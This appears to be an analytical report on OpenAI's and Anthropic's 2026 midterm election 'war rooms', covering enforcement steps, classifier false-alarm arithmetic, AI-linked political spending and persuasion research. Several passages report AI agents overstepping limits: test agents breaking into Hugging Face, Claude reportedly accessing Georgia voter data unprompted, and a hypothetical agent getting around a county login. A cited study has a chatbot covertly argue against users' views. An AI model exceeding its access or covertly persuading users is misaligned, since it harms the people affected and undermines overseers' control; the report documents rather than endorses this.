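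An AI company's ability to see such an attack depends on which model the attacker uses. When an attacker uses Claude through an account, Anthropic can check the commands for signs of a break-in, although security testers working with a client's permission may give similar commands. Resold access is harder to trace because the activity appears under another customer's name. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, the attack stays hidden until the target notices something wrong.

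## The war rooms at work, from late October to the count

OpenAI's war room became public knowledge on 28 October, when Politico and Parks, in the Washington Examiner, reported on it. That was six days before the vote and eight days after the Talarico video appeared. Anthropic's war room was in the news by election day, when 陈 reported that both companies had one. Either room may have opened before it was reported. OpenAI planned to keep its room running until officials had counted every vote, which can take weeks when a House race is close.

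Steven Lee Myers reported in The New York Times in November that OpenAI had more than a dozen people working round-the-clock shifts in San Francisco, and that Anthropic had analysts in San Francisco, New York and Washington. If OpenAI's figure covers all the shifts, four or five people were on duty at a time. Facebook's 2018 war room held about twice as many people as OpenAI's. Having analysts on both coasts probably made Anthropic's hours easier, since polls in New York open at 3 a.m. San Francisco time.

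Each war room was its company's first, though OpenAI had already formed an election team from several departments in 2024. Josh Lawson of OpenAI said the company's room built on years of earlier work by "bringing our teams together to respond quickly to emerging issues," according to WPXI. The shifts and the shared room were probably newer in 2026 than the kind of work. Lawson told NBC News that OpenAI's safeguards were meant to keep "bad actors" from using its products to reach more people more quickly.

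The staff had far more election traffic to watch on election day than in the weeks before. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics that day, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. In the sample week that Anthropic described in October, the share about elections or voting was 0.51%. Even if users behaved no worse, a tenfold rise in election conversations would produce roughly ten times as many alarms.

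### From a flag to a ban

Neither company's election plan explains how its war room worked, but both describe how the companies enforce their rules in ordinary weeks. The war room staff presumably followed much the same steps.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot, on the Sunday before the vote, for fifty posts complaining that the voting machines in one Arizona county have broken down, each in the voice of a different resident. A classifier flags the conversation. An analyst reads it and considers innocent explanations, such as a county clerk preparing a training exercise. If none fits, investigators look for other accounts that made similar requests or share the first account's payment details or network address. Somebody with the authority then decides whether the activity breaks the usage policy. If it does, engineers close the accounts and may also change the product so that the same request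 fails from a new account. Finally, a staff member warns the county's election office and any social media company where the posts might appear.

The companies have confirmed that most of these steps are part of their permanent work. OpenAI describes its steps in its May election plan. Anthropic's April election plan covers the early steps, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers what happens after investigators find an operation.

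| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Confirmed: detection systems | Confirmed: classifiers |
| Analyst review | Confirmed: "clear review processes," without details | Confirmed only for coordinated abuse |
| Link to other accounts | Confirmed: investigators look for patterns of misuse and covert operations | Confirmed: a threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse |
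| Decision | Not described | Not described |
| Ban or product change | Confirmed: restricts or ends access | Confirmed: disrupts the activity and strengthens safeguards |
| Notice to others | Confirmed: public reports, and tips to authorities and Meta in past cases | Confirmed: shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate" |

The decision is the least visible step, although a war room exists largely to speed it up. Neither plan explains who decides when an analyst and a company lawyer disagree, or whether that person can act overnight without an executive's approval. Facebook was more open in 2018, when it explained who had judged and removed the Brazilian posts.

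The companies also say little about how long each step takes. Anthropic describes cases that its investigators worked on over about eight months, involving suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions, among others. It chose them because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical misuse. OpenAI took about a year to get from the first fake Iranian article to the last ban. Investigations like these can't be finished in a day. On election day, a war room can more realistically stop one account, correct one answer or block one kind of image, and investigate who was behind it later.

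On 8 October Anthropic published a new version of its usage policy, with a single section on deceptive campaigns. The section covers hiding who is behind a message, boosting content with fake accounts or posts, and building tools for influence operations. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company already prohibited all this, but had scattered the rules across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new version took effect on 12 November, nine days after the vote. On election day, Anthropic's analysts could therefore ban the same behavior as they could afterward, but they had to work from the older, scattered rules.

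### Ten thousand false alarms

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a company with good classifiers still needs people. Suppose users have 10 million conversations about the election with a chatbot, and 100 of them are abusive. A classifier catches 95% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The classifier finds 95 of the 100 abusive conversations. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones (0.1%). The classifier rarely misjudges a conversation, but fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct because harmless conversations outnumber abusive ones by about 100,000 to one.

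If the company automatically banned everyone whose conversation the classifier flagged, it would shut out about 105 innocent users for every abusive one. Some of them would be reporters or campaign volunteers in their busiest week of the year. So people have to sort the flags. At three minutes each, 10,095 flags would take about 500 hours to read, or more than five days for twelve people doing nothing else for eight hours a day.

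Companies can reduce the number of flagged conversations people have to read by using a second, slower program that checks each one more thoroughly. If that program threw out 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, about 100 false alarms and 86 real cases would remain, which one person could read in a little over nine hours. The second program would also discard nine or ten real cases that the first classifier had caught.

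Grouping the flags by account helps even more. Suppose five accounts belonging to one influence operation produce all the abuse, and the rest of the 10 million conversations come from a million ordinary users with ten conversations each. Each of the five accounts would collect about 19 flags. If the false alarms fell at random, around 45 ordinary users would get two flags and probably none would get three. An analyst who started with accounts that had three or more flags would find the operation almost at once.

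False alarms aren't spread randomly across accounts. A teacher preparing a class on propaganda, for example, may set off the classifier every time she logs in. A careful operator can also open a hundred accounts and use each one once to avoid repeated flags. So investigators have to look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, and can't rely on counting flags.

Real rates of abuse may also differ considerably from the invented one. The handful of violations in the sample that Anthropic described in October implies a rate of about one in 250 election conversations. At that rate, 10 million conversations would include about 40,000 violations. The same classifier would catch 38,000 of them and still raise about 10,000 false alarms, so nearly four in five flags would be correct. The staff's main difficulty would then be the number of real violations. Most would presumably be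 small, such as one person asking for one false rumor. Coordinated operations are much rarer, so the invented numbers are probably more realistic for the investigators who look for them.

### Watching the companies' own models

Facebook's war room staff watched for bad behavior by users. According to Parks, OpenAI's staff also wanted to stop the company's own models from acting "in a rogue way," that is, doing something harmful that nobody asked for.

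This was a real concern because in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had a much milder scare shortly before the vote. On 26 October, Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) said that Claude had reportedly accessed the state's voter data without a person prompting it, and that officials saw no foul play. American states sell or publish much of their voter registration data, so accessing it does not necessarily involve a break-in.

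An agent that misbehaves during an election is harder to deal with than a user who does. If a campaign volunteer asks an agent to collect turnout figures from fifty county websites and the agent gets around a login page on one of them, banning the volunteer's account would not solve the problem, because the volunteer did nothing wrong. The staff would have to stop the agent, find out what it had read or changed, tell the county, and check whether other copies of the model were doing the same thing. County officials would also have to decide quickly whether to believe the AI company if it said the intrusion was an accident.

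Classifiers that look for harmful requests could easily miss such a case because the volunteer's request was harmless, so the company would have to examine what the agent did. OpenAI's election plan covers misuse by people but does not describe this kind of monitoring, which makes it less clear how the company would pursue its reported aim.

### Arguments for a war room

The most obvious advantage of a war room is speed. False claims about an election do most of their damage in the hours when people can still vote, or while they wait for a close result. A correction two days after the election doesn't help someone who stayed home because of a false claim. Facebook's claim that its room saved days of work in Brazil is plausible, since much of the delay in a large company comes from waiting for other departments.

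The chatbots' slow response to the Talarico video shows where faster work might help. Correcting the answers required only someone who had noticed the rumor and had permission to change them, not secret intelligence.

A war room can also provide that permission. An analyst can usually see that an answer is wrong, but an engineer has to change it, a policy expert has to check that the change is consistent with the company's rules, and a lawyer may want to look at it if it concerns a candidate. When they are all on the same shift, nobody has to find out who is responsible. OpenAI names several groups that work on election abuse, including Intelligence and Investigations, Safety, Security and Integrity. With that many teams, there is a real risk that each will think another is handling a problem.

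War rooms may also help people outside the company. A county official who finds that ChatGPT is giving the wrong closing time for the polls needs to reach someone who can fix it that afternoon. A direct contact at each AI company could partly make up for the weaker federal cooperation that DiMolfetta described. It is unclear whether the two war rooms offered one. OpenAI's plan includes briefings for the national associations of state election officials, but no emergency number, and Anthropic's April plan doesn't mention contact with election officials.

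### Arguments against

The war rooms are easiest to criticize as publicity. Companies tend to announce them, and reporters like to visit them. OpenAI discussed its center with Politico and NBC News before the vote. Both companies also had financial reasons to look responsible that autumn. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, noted in the summer that each was planning a very large stock market listing later in the year. Newton asked on election day whether the old playbook was working.

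Still, election work was a risky way to seek good press in 2026. Bernard recalled that Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave a politically neutral donation to support election offices in 2020, and that Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail over it. Any decision to block a picture or correct an answer about a candidate could have added to existing accusations of bias against conservatives. A company that cared only about its image might well have monitored the election quietly. The publicity gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the work was empty.

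The timing is a more serious problem. Texans had been voting for nine days when Politico reported on OpenAI's center. Bernard wrote in June, with the primaries under way, that all the major companies should ideally have had carefully built protections in place already. Some weaknesses can't be fixed in a few days, however many people work on them. Ahmed, who found it encouraging that OpenAI had caught the Iranian operation, wrote on 23 October that getting chatbots to recognize AI-made images would take time. War room staff could warn voters about a particular fake, but they could not make ChatGPT able to spot fakes in general before election day.

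The companies have a good answer to the charge that they started late, because their defenses predate the war rooms. Anthropic calls its classifiers and investigators an "always-on first line of defense," and OpenAI had banned the Iranian and Russian accounts weeks before the public knew about its center. But this answer also makes the war rooms look less important. If the permanent teams were already doing the work, the war rooms contributed only whatever they did faster. Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* describes much of what a war room promises as the work of permanent trust and safety and threat intelligence teams, which operate around the clock and share their findings with officials and other companies.

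The criticism that the war rooms had no outside check is harder to answer. The companies chose the rules, ran the classifiers, reviewed the flags and decided what to tell the public. Outsiders can test a chatbot by asking it questions, as the Brennan Center and NewsGuard did, but they can't test a war room that way. If ChatGPT stopped making a certain kind of picture on 2 November, a tester would see the change but wouldn't know whether war room staff had made it that night or engineers had planned it in September.

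Privacy explains part of this, since the companies can't let reporters read users' conversations. A detailed account of what the staff caught might also teach operators how to avoid detection next time. But a company could publish the number of flags its staff reviewed, the typical time from flag to decision, and the number of bans it reversed on appeal without revealing any conversations. Those figures would show whether the war room was faster than the ordinary process, which is its supporters' main claim. The company could also let an auditor read a sample of conversations under a confidentiality agreement.

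### Money in the same elections

The lack of an outside check matters more because people and groups close to both companies were spending money to influence who won. Much of that money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July, WYSU reported, citing figures from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign spending.

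Leading the Future, the group on OpenAI's side, gets most of its money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. WYSU does not list OpenAI itself among the main funders. The group had raised more than $75 million by mid-July and had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races, through a network that includes the super PACs Think Big and American Mission. It opposes candidates whose policies it thinks would stifle innovation or help China, and it wants national AI rules instead of separate state ones.

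Anthropic's link to its group is more direct, because the company gave the money itself. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit run by Republican and Democratic strategists. Such nonprofits may campaign for policies and take some part in elections. Super PACs affiliated with Public First Action, including Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values, had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by mid-July. The group wants AI companies to disclose more about their models, and it opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger ones.

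The two sides fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored a law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that super PACs that favor AI safety rules, including those on Anthropic's side, spent $19 million to support him in the Democratic primary, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. WYSU puts the total at more than $23 million for groups linked to the two companies. The difference may come from which groups each outlet counted. For example, the crypto investor Chris Larsen set up a separate super PAC that spent $3.3 million to support Bores.

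Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. No AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher, and in his victory speech he told the two companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you." Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to show other politicians what will happen if they regulate AI, or if they don't.

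Staff at both companies could face a conflict of interest when enforcing their election rules. Suppose one of Leading the Future's super PACs used ChatGPT to write three hundred text messages attacking a candidate. OpenAI bans scaled campaign messaging, so its staff would have to enforce the ban against a group that their company's president helps fund. Anthropic generally allows campaign material that doesn't deceive, so its staff would have to judge whether a message from a group their employer funds was misleading. That would give them much more room to favor the group.

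A war room can also favor one side through the order in which it handles rumors, since only a few people work each shift. A false story about a candidate who wants strict AI laws might wait three hours, while one about a friendlier candidate gets attention in twenty minutes. Nobody outside would notice, and the staff might not either.

The replies to this objection are mostly indirect. Anthropic argues that the policies it supports are not partisan, and that good AI governance would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." Leading the Future presents its spending as a defense of innovation and of America's lead over China. Reasonable people can accept either reason for giving the money, but neither addresses whether the donor should also judge election abuse. Anthropic's argument is more relevant, since a company that asks for outside scrutiny of its models would find it hard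 to object to scrutiny of its war room.

The companies have some better defenses. Neither WYSU nor Rogelberg reported any sign that the political spending had affected how either company enforced its election rules. The fight over Bores ended four months before news outlets reported on the war rooms, although both groups had plans and money for the general election. A biased decision would also be dangerous for the company, because anyone on shift could tell a reporter about it, and a Congress that already wanted to question AI executives would welcome the story.

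Those are reasons to think serious favoritism was unlikely, but they are stronger for a dramatic decision than for a three-hour delay. A company could address most of the objection by recording when each flag arrived and when staff acted on it. An auditor could then compare cases involving candidates the company's allies had supported with cases involving candidates they had opposed.

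## What was known after the vote, November and December 2026

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate on 3 November and did better than the polls had suggested. Researchers at Open Measures, which makes tools for tracking harmful content online, watched social media in the weeks around the vote and emailed subscribers a daily update. Three weeks after the election, the organisation's *After the Vote* concluded that the results had raised tensions in online political communities but had not led to disruptive activity offline.

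### Many rumors, little unrest

On election day, thousands of accounts spread reports of power outages and machine errors at polling places and speculated that somebody had caused the problems to keep Republicans from voting. That night, many of the same accounts called the vote counts statistically implausible and demanded federal investigations. Then Donald Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, and the rumors lost much of their force.

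Trump later shared posts on Truth Social suggesting that the midterms had not been "honest." Some commentators and activists took up the claim, but Open Measures did not see it spread widely or bring people onto the streets. In some communities it watched, users replied that they doubted Trump would do anything about it.

People needed little help from AI to create these rumors, since anyone can make up a short false explanation for a real power cut at a polling place. A remark by one politician seems to have done more to quiet the rumors than anything a technology company did. A war room could still have checked what its chatbot told people who asked whether the outages were deliberate.

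Before the vote, Open Measures had judged that the actions of federal officials and allied activists would strongly influence whether online threats became real ones. Federal officials brought unsuccessful lawsuits over ballot counting, charged people with registering illegally, sent a record number of election monitors and offered a $1 million reward to people who reported voter fraud. But they did far less than some activists wanted, and none of these steps appeared to affect the results much.

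Some Republican officials also pushed back against election denialism. The day after the vote, a county official in Arizona warned fellow Republicans that it needed to stop, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026). Arizona had been a center of fraud theories since Trump lost there in 2020. State lawmakers pursued an audit after that loss, and it found no fraud.

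On 20 November, NPR's Miles Parks (2026) reported in *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* that fewer than half of Republicans in new polling considered the midterms "free and fair." The calm after the vote therefore did not mean that people trusted the result, because people can distrust an election without posting about it or protesting in the street.

### What the companies published

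On election day, WPXI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged to fight election misinformation and guide voters. A month later, news coverage does not seem to have included figures from either company on what its war room caught, such as the number of accounts banned, operations stopped or wrong answers corrected. Anthropic published a look back at the midterms. Its figures on election-day traffic indicate how much activity the staff had to monitor, but not how much abuse they stopped.

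Molly Parks reported that OpenAI's staff were watching for misuse by people and rogue behavior by the models. A useful account from OpenAI would cover both. If the models caused no incidents, readers would also need to know how hard the staff had looked for them.

OpenAI published its report on the invented Iranian journalists more than a month after it banned the last account, so an operation it stopped on 3 November might not become public until spring. The lack of figures in early December is therefore weak evidence, either way, of how much the war rooms found.

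Congress may get an answer sooner. Greg Casar had said that Democrats would call AI chief executives to testify if they won the House, which they did. From January, a committee could ask for the numbers.

### What election officials needed

Days before the vote, New York University's Center for Social Media, AI and Politics and the Knight-Georgetown Institute organized a meeting of researchers and policy experts at Georgetown University to discuss AI and elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) described the meeting on 19 November, but the speakers had met before the results were known.

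Lia Merivaki of Washington State University presented survey data showing that election officials worried mainly about whether AI produces accurate election content and whether AI-made content would undermine public trust, which they consider their most valuable asset. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a large communication gap between AI companies and election officials. As a result, many officials lacked access to tools that could help them with tasks such as quickly writing voter information for their own jurisdiction. Some had access but lacked the time or skills to use the tools.

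Merivaki pointed out that no federal law governs AI in elections and advised state and local governments to make their own rules. Linzer wanted companies, officials and civil society groups to work together well before 2028. A temporary war room does little to meet this need because it closes after the election.

Kevin Greene of Princeton University had tested how accurately chatbots and AI search summaries answered questions about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Bode and Groome report that accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95 percent, although some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

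Pew's October survey implies that about 3 percent of US adults, or some 8 million people, were asking chatbots about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If each asked one question and 5 to 8 percent of the answers were wrong, roughly 400,000 to 640,000 people got a wrong answer. Most of those errors probably didn't cause anyone to lose their vote, because people check what they read or ask about things they already partly know. But a voter who misses a deadline rarely posts about it, so this harm would hardly show up in social media monitoring.

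Jonathan Nagler of New York University had found that between 5 and 18 percent of queries were political in conversations with Grok and in WildChat, a collection of donated ChatGPT conversations. People asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for. Chatbots therefore have more chances to misinform voters than obvious openings to argue with them.

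### Whether AI could have changed votes

In experiments, AI models are very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the three experiments on political opinion, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI model. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

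The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat about a nonpolitical topic did. No group of people matched them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

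The models' advantage seems to have come from writing more, faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

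When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect by November, though one on the Sunday before the vote might still matter.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence, both compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic. So the models could change what people did as well as what they said, at least when very little money was at stake. The researchers warn that people may respond differently when they choose a candidate.

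Other experiments came closer to campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Of the companies tested, Anthropic therefore faced the greatest risk if someone used its chatbot to canvass voters.

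David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side in conversations about candidates in real elections, then measured changes in opinions and voting intentions, as AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes. In the US experiment, on the 2024 presidential race, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That was roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025.

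In all of these studies, the researchers arranged for people to hear the argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

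Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Kalla and the other researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. The covert chatbot may have had little effect partly because people seldom brought up the policy.

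About half of US adults use a chatbot, so if every chatbot covertly pushed the same way, a one-point shift among users would move overall opinion by about half a point. That could decide a very close race if votes moved as easily as views on an economic policy, which they probably don't. Making every chatbot push the same way would also require the chatbot makers to cooperate or somebody to tamper with their models, so a foreign operator with a ChatGPT account could not do it.

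This experiment and Hackenburg's both measured people's views on policies, not how they voted, and many people vote for the same party whatever they think of a particular tax. The participants also heard from one persuader at a time, while voters in a contested race hear from both sides, their families and television.

### Getting voters to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. Most experiments measure acceptance among people who have already agreed to receive the message. Two months before the midterms, Simon (2026) similarly argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that AI's ability to persuade might be hard to turn into real influence.

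CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described midterm campaigns that used AI to text with voters, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reported that only 1.7% of targeted voters replied in one campaign. Of those who replied, 10 to 20% kept the conversation going for an hour or more.

If that campaign had texted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would have replied. Even if each of them had moved by the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the average shift among all 100,000 would have been about 0.2 points.

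Tadepalli also argues that the election results show no sign of AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made ads, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This is good evidence against a huge effect, but not against a small one. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the ads, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point shift. The ads are also weak evidence about chatbots, because viewers cannot argue with a television ad, even one made with AI.

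Tadepalli's other evidence is that foreign operations have been weak. OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, rated none of the five operations above 2 on the IO Breakout Scale. That evidence is out of date, since the Iranian articles and the Russian operation in Latin America were later rated 4 and 5, respectively. Neither rating shows that the operation changed anyone's vote, but operators had clearly got better at reaching real audiences.

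### Why a quiet election proves little

There are at least three possible explanations for the calm after 3 November. The war rooms may have stopped serious attacks. Attackers may have been weak or may not have bothered. Or they may have succeeded in ways nobody has noticed, as the Iranian operators did for months before OpenAI caught them. Trump's acceptance of the results would have helped maintain the calm in all three cases.

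A calculation with invented numbers shows why one election without a crisis is only weak evidence that the war rooms worked. Suppose an election without war rooms has a 5% chance of a visible crisis caused by AI, and perfect war rooms reduce that chance to zero. Someone who starts out thinking the war rooms are equally likely to be perfect or useless should be about 51% confident that they are perfect after one election without a crisis. Reaching 95% would take 58 such elections in a row, or more than a century of federal elections.

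The answer depends heavily on how likely a crisis was without the war rooms. If that chance was 50%, one quiet election would raise the person's confidence that the war rooms work from 50% to 67%. People who expected AI to wreck the midterms therefore have more reason to credit the war rooms than people who never took the threat seriously.

The 2024 elections had already raised the same problem, and people drew different lessons from them. The Brennan Center and Senator Warner saw little sign that AI deception had affected the results but still took the threat seriously. Tadepalli treats the weak operations of 2024 as a sign that AI persuasion does not work well outside experiments.

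Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a war room in 2024, and no one could show that AI caused an election-changing crisis that year. This makes it harder to credit the war rooms with the calm of 2026. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had an election team in 2024 and the models available to attackers were much weaker then.

The companies' internal records could distinguish between some of the explanations. If the war rooms had stopped serious attacks, the records should include accounts that staff banned during an operation. There would be few such cases if attackers had stayed away, but also if they had got past the classifiers. To tell these two possibilities apart, somebody outside the companies would have to search social media and news sites for operations from October and November, then ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether the operators had used their models.
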